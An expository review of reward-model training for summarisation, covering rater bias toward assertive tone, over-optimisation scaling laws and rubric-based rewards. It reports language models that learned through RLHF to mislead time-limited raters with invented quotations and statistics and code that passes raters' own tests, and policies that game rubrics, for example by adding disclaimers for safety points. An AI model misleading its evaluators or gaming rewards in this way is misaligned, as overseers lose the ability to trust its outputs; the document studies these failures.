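Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a single preference score reflects the errors that matter. They had language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. One group of raters scored each of 900 outputs from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group checked each output for ten kinds of error, including false statements and unfaithfulness to the source.

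The researchers then fitted a regression to see how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and unfaithfulness also lowered it, but much less. Four kinds of error showed no effect, but they were so rare that the experiment was unlikely to detect one. A model trained on these overall scores would learn to avoid refusals before it learned to avoid inventing things.

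That may be partly because raters look for what they are asked to look for. Raters who had checked for specific errors gave overall scores that tracked the errors more closely than the scores from raters who hadn't. This supports the suggestion that, in the 2026 comparison of human and model summaries, scoring content first made raters less easily swayed by fluent writing.

In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether tone affects the errors people notice. They told the models to answer cautiously, assertively, or in simple or complex language, and hid these instructions from the raters. They collected 1,500 outputs and carefully checked 300 of them themselves to estimate the true error rate. The table shows the percentage of outputs marked as containing an error, excluding refusals.

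| Tone | Unfaithful, according to raters | Unfaithful, according to researchers | Factually wrong, according to raters | Factually wrong, according to researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8.5 | 14.6 | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| No instruction | 5.0 | 15.2 | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Assertive | 2.6 | 19.3 | 2.2 | 24.6 |

Assertive outputs contained the most errors, but raters reported the fewest in them. In cautious outputs, raters marked factual errors more than half as often as the researchers did, but in assertive outputs they did so less than a tenth as often. Raters had been told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, so they didn't miss the errors simply because they had no way to check.

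The researchers' error rates in the table are less precise than they look, because each is based on about 60 outputs (300 split among five tones) and roughly 7 to 15 errors. The researchers also knew what they were testing for. But the raters' figures come from many more outputs and fall steadily as the tone becomes more confident. For those figures to be right, the true error rate would have to fall just as steeply.

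Overall scores also rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68). The researchers caution that this may be because good answers tend to sound more assertive, rather than because assertiveness makes answers seem better. They also found that Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models rated equally good. This is only weak evidence about the effect of RLHF, because the models differed in many other ways.

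The figures combine three tasks, one of which was summarizing news. Still, a summary like C should benefit. "Stops migraines" is more assertive and less accurate than "cut attacks by a quarter", so raters who trust a confident tone would reward the error.

### Raters who can't check the source

Wen and colleagues studied what happens when raters don't have time to verify an answer, using question answering and programming tasks rather than summarisation. In the question-answering task, a model read a story of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Raters could consult the story but had only three minutes to decide which answer was right. Just reading the story would take about a quarter of an hour at an ordinary speed. In the programming task, the model wrote a program, and raters had ten minutes to decide whether it worked.

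For the stories, the researchers trained models using two reward models, one based on general chatbot preferences and the other on judgements of arguments like these. For the programs, they scored the code during training on whether it passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that raters mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. Reinforcement learning changed the raters' verdicts considerably, with little change in how often the models were right.

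| Task and training score | Increase in outputs raters approved | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

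With the specialised reward model, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time on a question with two possible answers, which is worse than random guessing. The trained models had learned to support wrong answers with invented quotations and statistics, and with arguments that were no longer self-contradictory. Their faulty programs were harder to read but passed the tests that raters wrote. Raters were putting in effort, since they used the full three minutes on the stories and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's.

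Wen and colleagues present this as the result of ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and dispute that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The reward models for the story task never received the story, so they could only score how plausible an argument sounded. The policy received a shortened version, and the critics estimate that 86% to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from it. When they reran the training, the policy gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

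Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward model. This time they gave both models the full story, used the newer Llama 3.1 and asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the full story.

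The original team replied that truncation and limited information are realistic, since real raters often can't check long texts. That is a fair description of many raters, but the paper hadn't mentioned these features of its training. The critics didn't repeat the study with human raters, retrain with the specialised reward model or rerun the programming task, where they found a milder form of the same truncation. They accept that training on human approval can teach models to mislead, but they object to treating these numbers as an estimate of how much ordinary RLHF does so.

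The two studies suggest that access to the source matters more than RLHF itself. If a policy can find the right answer and is scored higher for it, giving that answer is an easier way to earn reward than inventing evidence. Wen and colleagues' control experiment also supports this. Models trained directly on correctness became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled raters far less often.

OpenAI's raters could check summaries against the Reddit posts, which were at most 512 tokens long and took a minute or two to read. A rater comparing summaries of a 300-page trial report could not check them so easily, much like the people who had three minutes with a long story. If the reward model also receives only part of the report, it can score a confident but wrong summary of the missing pages as highly as a correct one.

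## When optimisation goes past what the judgements support

Training on raters' choices can make summaries worse even if the raters can check every summary against its source and judge exactly what the designers meant. This is because the policy learns from a reward model's predictions of those choices, and some of the predictions are wrong. Over-optimisation is training so hard on a proxy, such as the reward model, that the proxy's score keeps rising while performance on the real target gets worse.

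### Why harder selection finds more errors

A summary can get a high score because it is good or because the reward model's error happens to favour it. The summaries with the highest scores tend to have both advantages. Suppose the proxy score is $\hat{X} = X + Z$, where $X$ is true quality and $Z$ is an independent error, both normal with an average of 0. Then the expected quality of a summary with score $\hat{x}$ is

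$$E[X \mid \hat{X} = \hat{x}] = \hat{x}\cdot\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

If quality and error vary equally, half of any increase in the score reflects higher quality, on average. A summary that scores 1 has a quality of 0.5 on average, and one that scores 4 has a quality of 2, so the gap between score and quality grows from 0.5 to 2.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, also use this formula to point out that errors of this kind can't explain why summaries get worse, because true quality falls behind the score but keeps rising. Summaries get worse only if the errors are larger among unusual outputs, which the reward model rarely saw in training. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, a reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

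*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example that we can apply to summaries. A model writes a good summary 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time and a bad one 2% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, because it also counts an irrelevant feature that the bad summary has a lot of. We can calculate what best-of-$N$ would do from these numbers.

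| Summaries drawn | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 16 | 0.626 | 0.762 |
| 64 | 0.635 | 0.537 |

With a few draws, the reward model mostly compares the good summary with the mediocre one, and it ranks them correctly. With 64 draws, the bad summary has a 73% chance of being among them, and the reward model scores it highest whenever it appears. This reward model would have been very accurate in a test on ordinary pairs of summaries.

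### The 2020 tests

Stiennon and colleagues looked for this effect in their own system. They trained a series of policies against an early version of the smaller reward model, with progressively weaker KL penalties, and had raters compare the results with the original TL;DRs. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, raters' preferences fell increasingly short of what the reward model predicted, and eventually raters liked the higher-scoring summaries less.

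Halving the penalty coefficient from 0.10 to 0.05 raised the policy's divergence from 3.8 nats to 19. The researchers published samples from a policy that had reached 250 nats. If its summaries filled the 48-token limit, each token was on average about 180 times as likely as under the imitation model.

A 28-year-old man posted about wanting to learn gymnastics, and the policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Nearly all the published samples share this style, with the same misspellings and a closing plea such as "pls halp". The pleas may come from the smaller reward model's bias, described earlier, towards summaries that end with "What should I do?" The researchers note that the samples still convey the rough gist of each post.

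A parallel test used best-of-$N$ to compare ROUGE with three reward models, drawing up to 2,048 summaries per post from the smaller imitation model, which corresponds to 6.6 nats. With ROUGE as the score, quality peaked sooner and at a substantially lower preference rate than with any of the reward models. The starting model and selection method were the same throughout, so the difference must come from the proxies. With a better proxy, quality peaks higher and after more optimisation.

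### The shape of the curve

Tracing the whole curve with human raters would be expensive, because measuring small changes in quality at many points takes many labels. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the humans and treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on most of them, and then optimised against the smaller models while tracking the gold reward. The prompts were general instructions, not only requests for summaries.

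They write the results in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-$N$ and for reinforcement learning, the gain in gold reward is

$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ come from fitting the curves to data, and they differ between the two methods. The gain rises faster when $a$ is larger, and the proxy's errors start to reduce it sooner when $b$ is larger. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak for best-of-$N$ at $d = a/2b$, where the gain is $a^2/4b$, and the peak for reinforcement learning at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. The best-of-$N$ gain falls back to zero at $d = a/b$, where the divergence is four times its value at the peak.

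The researchers chose the best-of-$N$ formula using data from up to 1,000 draws, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 draws, or about 10 nats. They are less sure of the other formula near the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep slope.

Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so they withstood more optimisation. More comparisons also helped, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 four times made no difference, but training on 8,000 different ones helped a lot. Making the policy larger hardly moved the peak.

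Surprisingly, policies trained with the KL penalty had the same gold reward at any given divergence as those trained without it. The penalty only determined the divergence at which training settled, so it worked like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their settings. If it holds for summaries, the coefficient of 0.05 in the 2020 runs set how far the policies diverged but did not improve the summaries at any given divergence.

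Dropping the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall with methods such as DPO. Collecting new labels as the policy changes helps, because they cover the kinds of output it now produces. If training covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model, the reinforcement learning formula predicts an extra gain of $b\,d\log k$. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds in a simulation with a gold reward model. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

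### How far a set of comparisons can take a model

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the possible gain depends on the number of comparisons. In their model, the average gain in gold reward over the starting policy is at most

$$\Delta \le s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

$K$ is the KL divergence that the designers allow, in nats, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the gold reward among possible responses. The chance that a given response is a candidate answer to a given prompt is $p$, which represents how much comparisons made for one prompt help with another. At $p = 1$, every comparison helps with every prompt.

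The proof combines two limits. One comes from the divergence. A policy that chooses without any information about quality gains nothing on average. A standard inequality restricts how much an average can change when the probabilities shift by $K$ nats. For normally distributed rewards and any positive number $t$, it gives

$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t s^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/s$, where it equals $s\sqrt{2K}$.

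The other limit comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and on average at most $2pM$ of those are candidates for the prompt at hand. In the model, the comparisons carry no information about any other response, so choosing one of the others gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of these $2pM$ candidates, and the best of $n$ normal draws is on average at most $s\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean. The 1 in the formula covers the case where no candidate appears in the data. Noisy labels leave the bound unchanged, and Aouad and colleagues prove that some policies come within a constant factor of it.

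The designers should therefore let $K$ grow roughly as $\log(pM)$. Allowing less divergence wastes data, while allowing more can't add to the guaranteed gain and may introduce the proxy's errors. For the 64,832 comparisons of 2020, with the generous assumption that $p = 1$, the amount of data becomes the limit at 11.8 nats. Doubling the number of comparisons would add only 0.7 nats and raise the maximum gain by 3%. Raising it by 10% would take about 770,000 comparisons, 12 times the 2020 number.

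The final policies of 2020 reached divergences of 14 and 18 nats, and raters still preferred them to the imitation models. This doesn't refute the bound, because some of the divergence under PPO comes from changes unrelated to quality. The bound also assumes that learning one summary is bad because it swaps two people's roles gives no information about the next summary with the same fault. A real reward model built from a language model can generalise from one to the other, so it could exceed the bound. So 11.8 nats is a poor stopping rule, but the bound's logarithmic form is still a useful warning that more data may help only a little.

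The bound also levels off, while the measured curves turn down. An ideal proxy would give an average score to any response it had no information about, and optimising it harder would do no harm. Real reward models extrapolate, and sometimes give very high scores to outputs unlike any the raters saw.

To test the theory, the researchers used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the number of draws, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold reward. With the smallest proxy and error-free labels, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$, the predicted form, explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line. But a curve based on $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than the predicted form when a third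 of the labels were wrong. The experiment therefore strongly supports diminishing returns, but gives less support to the exact formula. It also stops at 8 nats, used no human raters and trained no policy.

### When readers have different peaks

All these results measure quality by one fixed standard. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes this explicit by defining over-optimisation as a measurable decline under a stronger evaluation signal. Someone has to choose that signal, and it can be wrong. One question in the study by Gao and colleagues was a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and scored 0.55. By the gold standard, the extra optimisation improved the answer, even though "A sponge" was already right. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments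 leave out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

There may be no single correct standard for a good summary. Each admissible weighting of the criteria defines its own gold reward. Further training might make the summaries longer and more detailed. They would then keep improving for a reader who cares most about coverage after they had started to get worse for one who values brevity.

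Suppose the best-of-$N$ curve has $a = 1$ for both readers, with $b = 0.1$ for the one who wants coverage and $b = 0.2$ for the one who wants brevity. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from any experiment. The gain then peaks at $d = 5$ (25 nats) for the first reader and at $d = 2.5$ (6.25 nats) for the second.

| KL divergence (nats) | Gain for the reader who wants coverage | Gain for the reader who wants brevity |
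|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6.25 | 1.88 | 1.25 |
| 16 | 2.40 | 0.80 |
| 25 | 2.50 | 0 |
| 36 | 2.40 | −1.20 |

More training helps both readers up to 6.25 nats, helps the first but harms the second between 6.25 and 25 nats, and harms both beyond that. If both weightings are admissible, it is indeterminate in the middle range whether the summaries are getting better, and so whether over-optimisation has begun. At 25 nats, the summaries are the best this training can produce for the first reader, but no better than before training for the second. Reaching 25 nats by best-of-$N$ would take about 200 billion draws, so the example applies the formula far beyond its tested range. But the argument depends only on the two curves peaking at different points, and the peak of the reinforcement learning formula also moves with $b$.

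A designer could average the two readers' gains, which gives $b = 0.15$ and a peak at 11 nats. But giving the first reader three times the weight of the second moves the peak to 16 nats. Choosing these weights means making the decision that the raters' instructions left open. An average score can also misrepresent the raters. Suppose most of them prefer summary A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. As *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) points out, no single score can consistently represent pooled judgements that contain such a cycle.

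Steiner's essay on value learning, *Goodhart*, draws a similar conclusion about human values in general. Steiner denies that people have a unique set of true values, and holds that there are several acceptable ways to infer what someone wants. The usual argument is that optimising a proxy makes it diverge from people's true values. The same argument then shows that the different inferred values diverge from one another under optimisation. This matches the table, where the readers' gains are close at first and diverge as training continues. Not every judgement is relative, though, since no reasonable reader would want the summaries from the 250-nat policy.

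*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers a proxy that rises with every attribute people care about but trades the attributes off at different rates than people would. The paper proves that optimising such a proxy without limit can lead to any outcome on the Pareto frontier, where improving one attribute means giving up some of another, including the one people value least. In the paper's example, an AI system runs a restaurant and optimises for both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction, yet it ends up serving as many meals as possible with no satisfaction at all.

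The theorem shows only that such a proxy exists, not that training is likely to produce it. It also allows extreme trade-offs that no reasonable reader would accept. With the two sets of weights used earlier for the migraine summaries, the damage is smaller, and neither set selects C. The first reader's weights select B, which scores 1 point out of 7 lower than A by the second reader's weights. The second reader's weights select A, which scores only 0.1 lower than B by the first reader's.

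Some experimental evidence supports separate turning points. Developers often build a reward by adding up several reward models, each covering one aspect of quality. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) note that the weights are hard to choose, and they propose a method that keeps each component below the threshold where it stops being a useful proxy. Their experiments showed that these thresholds shift depending on how the components correlate. But finding a threshold also requires a gold standard. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes training without a KL penalty, plotting the gold score and marking where it starts to fall, so two readers with different gold scores would mark different places.

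### Noticing the turn

Without a gold reward model, designers have to ask people whether the summaries are still improving. Even if everyone shares one standard, this takes many judgements. Suppose raters prefer a model's summaries to the TL;DRs 65% of the time, and 62% of the time after more training. Designers would need about 2,000 comparisons at each stage for that difference to reach twice its standard error.

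If raters hold different standards, more comparisons may not help. Suppose half of them want coverage and half want brevity, as in the table, and they compare summaries from the 6.25-nat and 25-nat policies. Half prefer the earlier policy and half the later one, so each wins 50% of the comparisons and the further training appears to have made no difference. If 70% of the raters want coverage, the later policy wins 70% of the comparisons and seems clearly better, even though the further training has undone all the earlier improvement for the other 30%.

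The 2020 data show how hard it is to interpret such signs. The larger reward model agreed with raters on 69.7% of pairs from the imitation model, but on only 62.3% of pairs from the larger feedback-trained policy. The raters' agreement with one another also fell, from 70.8% to 60.4%. If raters split the same way on every pair, even a perfect predictor of the majority would match a single rater about 82% of the time at the first rate and 73% at the second, a drop of about 9 points, compared with 7 for the reward model. The policy may have produced summaries that the reward model judged less reliably, or the reward model may have been as reliable as before but the better summary in each pair was less well defined. The agreement rates are too uncertain to tell which explanation is right.

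Separate results for each rater would be more informative. Even if each pair has only one rater, a rater usually judges many pairs, so designers could check whether the policy's win rate keeps rising with some raters while it falls with others. If it falls with all of them, the policy is probably over-optimised by any standard the raters hold.

Comparing several reward models takes fewer resources, but it can miss disagreement among raters. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposes training a group of reward models and combining their scores to limit overoptimisation. The scores tend to diverge on outputs unlike the training data, which helps catch a policy that has started to write phrases like "pls halp". But if the models all learn from the same pooled comparisons, they can all learn the same compromise between coverage and brevity, and give similar scores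 to a summary that would divide the raters.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward wherever people's judgements vary. This would slow training both where readers' interests differ and where raters made mistakes. The method requires several judgements of the same output, which OpenAI didn't collect for most of its Reddit comparisons.

Some of the decline may not show up in any score. Lambert describes models that feel worse to use after too much preference training, even without measurable reward hacking, because they have become verbose, flattering or rigid. Whether a summary is too verbose depends on how much detail the reader wants, so here too readers could disagree about when training should have stopped.

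## Whether to sharpen the target or leave it open

Designers who can't fully define a good summary can try to define it better, or accept the gaps and plan for them. People who write contracts face the same choice. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties probably don't mean this seemingly complete agreement to hold if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Contracts have such gaps because nobody can foresee every case, covering the foreseeable ones takes time, and a court can't verify some of them. The paper argues that the rewards used to train AI systems have gaps for much the same reasons.

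Parties to a contract who expect to learn more may deliberately leave a term open and renegotiate it later, or let a better-informed third party settle it. OpenAI's 2020 team did something similar when it gave raters no fixed weights and discussed hard cases with them as they came up. But law and custom can supply a term missing from a contract, whereas a reward model's scores on points left open depend on whatever it happened to learn from the comparisons.

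Researchers have proposed asking raters easier questions, removing unreliable judgements, recording disagreement instead of averaging it away, and replacing preference with a standard suited to the system's purpose.

### Asking for faults instead of rankings

Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking people to describe a summary's faults or correct them, after their raters struggled to pick the best of four flawed summaries. Suppose Summary C of the migraine trial, which says that the drug "stops migraines", also omits the dizzy spells. One rater might object to the overstatement and another to the omission. They would disagree about which fault is worse, but each would probably accept that the other had found a real one. That agreement would make it easier to check the raters' work.

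Some questions that look easier turn out not to be. An earlier version of the same study asked raters for marks out of 10. Good raters used the scale differently from each other, and their standards drifted as the model's output changed. When most marks were 7s and 8s, a careless rater could also pass the quality checks with a simple strategy.

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, tried training a model on written feedback. They took 100 Reddit posts from the 2020 data, had a language model summarise each one, and wrote feedback on each summary. The model then produced 20 revisions of each summary, and a separate program picked the revision closest in meaning to the feedback. They then trained GPT-3 to imitate the chosen revisions.

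On 100 new posts, people preferred the feedback-trained model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 51% of the time, compared with 44% for a model trained on the unrevised summaries. When the two models were compared directly, people preferred the feedback-trained model's summaries 57% of the time, but the standard error was 5 points, so this could be chance. The evidence that the model used the feedback is stronger. The chosen revisions addressed at least one point of the feedback in 72% of cases, compared with 15% when the model revised its summary without seeing any feedback.

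Matching the TL;DRs after 100 pieces of feedback is impressive, although many TL;DRs are poor. The method also doesn't remove all of the old difficulty. A critic who asks for two more facts doesn't say how much longer the summary may become, so the length is left to the model. The researchers still had people rank summaries to find out whether the training had worked.

### Rubrics and what they leave out

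A rubric is a checklist of merits and faults that someone writes in advance. An AI judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the summary meets it and 0 otherwise. This approach is attractive because anyone can read and change the criteria, which they can't do with the standard of overall quality that a reward model learns. Song and colleagues' experiments also support splitting up the judgement, since checking each sentence and key fact led to better summaries than giving a single overall score.

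*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that when a rubric's score is a weighted sum, a summary can make up for failing an important criterion by meeting easy ones. The table scores two possible summaries of the migraine trial with an invented rubric.

| Criterion | Weight | Detailed summary | Plain summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the dizzy spells | 5 | No | Yes |
| Gives the size of the fall in attacks | 3 | Yes | Yes |
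| Mentions the placebo | 2 | Yes | No |
| Gives the length of the trial | 2 | Yes | No |
| Advises the reader to ask a doctor | 1 | Yes | No |
| Reward | | 8/13 ≈ 0.62 | 8/13 ≈ 0.62 |

The detailed summary leaves out the main risk and still ties with the plain one, which reports it. A designer could instead award the first 8 points only if a summary meets both of the first two criteria. The detailed summary would then score 0.38, and the plain one would still score 0.62. This fixes the example, but only because the designer has decided that no amount of other detail makes up for leaving out the dizziness.

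In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how badly a policy can exploit a rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions, and checked its answers with a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). They separated errors in how the judge applies the rubric, which correspond to the weak proxy discussed earlier, from important omissions in the rubric itself, which correspond to the mistaken target.

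A better judge greatly reduced the first fault. The researchers took the criteria that the training judge marked as newly met and measured the share that the whole panel rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a stronger one. The most common error was giving full credit to an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion.

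The second fault remained. With the rubric, the panel of three models preferred the medical model trained with the stronger judge to the original on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original on 78.4%. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance, 0.85 for factual correctness and 1.02 for overall quality.

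The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and under 9% depended on whether its claims were true or on what it left out. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can earn the points for safety by adding a standard disclaimer. The last row of the invented rubric has the same weakness.

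This evidence is limited because Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training setup once and relied on AI models for the overall verdicts. They also didn't rebalance the rubrics to see whether the harm went away, so their explanation rests on correlations. A reader who cares only about completeness might prefer the trained model's answers, but those answers also contained more incorrect claims, a flaw that is hard to dismiss as a matter of taste.

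Summaries should be somewhat less vulnerable than open-ended answers. A length limit prevents much padding, and a judge can check every claim against the source. So one criterion, that the source supports everything in the summary, covers many faults that nobody thought to list. But a summary made up of true statements can meet that criterion and still give a false impression.

Two other proposals try to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the policy can't learn to satisfy one fixed list. It tests for exploitation by comparing the training judge's marks with a stronger judge's on each criterion, which can't reveal a fault that no criterion mentions. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training starts. But somebody has to look at the output without the rubric, as the panel did, to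 find out that the rubric has omitted something important. So the undefined judgement of overall quality is still needed, if only as a check.

### Removing unreliable judgements

Ghafouri and colleagues found that dropping raters who have no real preference, or who contradict themselves, can change the result a great deal. They used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

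When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of requests. This happened because the inconsistent raters were also more lenient. The more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average.

However, a flipped verdict isn't necessarily better. A rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the scale itself may explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. If so, the filter selects strict raters as well as careful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

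For summaries, the evidence mostly points the other way. Dropping the raters who agreed least with others didn't help OpenAI's reward model in 2020. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) used the same data but sorted the pairs of summaries, instead of the people, by how much raters agreed. Raters split 11 to 11 over two summaries of a post about a road trip across the US, but voted 22 to 0 for one summary of a post about dating a married man.

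They built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one covering the range of agreement in the original data, and a random sample. The reward model trained on the set with a range of agreement best predicted raters' choices on new pairs, and the one trained on the low-agreement set was clearly the worst. The researchers also compared the models' scores with the expert ratings in SummEval. The table gives the correlations (Kendall's $\tau$) for the most accurate version of each model.

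| Comparisons used in training | Coherence | Consistency with the article | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The random sample had nearly the same spread of agreement as the set chosen to cover the range, yet their correlations for consistency were 0.69 and 0.35. Differences of this size can evidently arise without any real difference in agreement. The results are therefore weak evidence that unanimous pairs teach a model about faithfulness and mixed pairs about relevance, though the idea is plausible, because people agree more readily about a false statement than about what matters. The poor result for the low-agreement set is more convincing, because that set came last in every column.

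The pairwise loss suggests why a mixture works well. Suppose a share $p$ of raters prefer the first summary of a pair, and the reward model currently scores it higher than the second by $\Delta$. The average loss on that pair is

$$-p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

The slope of the loss with respect to $\Delta$ is $\sigma(\Delta) - p$, so training pushes the score difference up with a force of $p - \sigma(\Delta)$. If the model starts with no preference, $\sigma(\Delta)$ is 0.5, and the force is 0.5 for a unanimous pair, 0.2 for a 70–30 split and 0 for the evenly split road trip pair. Once the model gives the unanimous choice a probability of 95%, that pair's force drops to 0.05, which is less than the 0.2 from a 70–30 split that the model still considers even. An evenly divided pair affects training only when the model favors one summary, and it then pushes the model's probability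 back toward 0.5. If such a pair has just one label, that label is equally likely to favor either summary.

These findings seem to conflict because the studies tested different things. Ghafouri and colleagues removed people and counted how many verdicts changed. OpenAI's researchers also removed people, but they had already trained their raters and fired the worst, so there was less noise left to remove. They also measured success by how well the reward model predicted choices from the same group, which wouldn't reveal a bias the group shared. Gooding and Mansoor selected pairs instead of people, and raters can disagree about a pair without any of them being unreliable. Each of the 22 people who judged the road trip pair might have repeated their own answer a month later.

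A sensible policy would drop raters who contradict themselves on pairs where one summary is clearly better, such as an accurate summary and a copy with two people's roles swapped, and keep pairs on which consistent raters disagree. None of these studies tests that combination. If designers instead drop raters who disagree with the majority, they make the data cleaner by discarding readers with different priorities.

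### Keeping the disagreement

The opposite approach is to stop forcing raters to agree on a winner. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 20 people in Malaysia chatbot answers to 107 questions. Each question had three answers and three judges, who marked each answer as acceptable or not and gave a reason. For 79% of the questions, at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority of the judges. A method that keeps only the most popular answer would have discarded the others.

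In the paper's opening example, someone asks when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, so people can reasonably accept either date. A forced choice would record one date as better.

The 79% is less striking than it sounds, because participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. Suppose every judgement were an independent draw with that chance of acceptance. An answer would then win at least two of its three votes with probability

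$$q = 3(0.65)^2(0.35) + (0.65)^3 \approx 0.72$$

and the chance that at least two of the three answers did so would be $3q^2(1-q) + q^3$, or about 80%. If a majority isn't enough and all three judges must accept an answer, the observed figure falls to 21.5%, while independent draws would give about 18%. So the headline number shows that people are often willing to accept more than one answer. It doesn't show that they agree about which ones. The written reasons are better evidence of that, because they often give a coherent case for an answer that a single-winner rule would discard.

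The study shows how such a rule can create a winner. Under the rule, the first answer won on 57 questions and the third on only 14, although the first had majority support on 79 questions and the third on 73. On 44 questions, answers tied for first place, so the tie-breaking method decided the result.

We can infer little about summaries from the 79% itself, because Chua and colleagues chose questions about religion, language, politics and work on which Malaysians' backgrounds might lead them to different answers. People who disagree about a Reddit summary are usually weighing detail against length, and many pairs of summaries have a clear winner. As in that study, though, a forced choice between summaries can hide a rater's willingness to accept either one.

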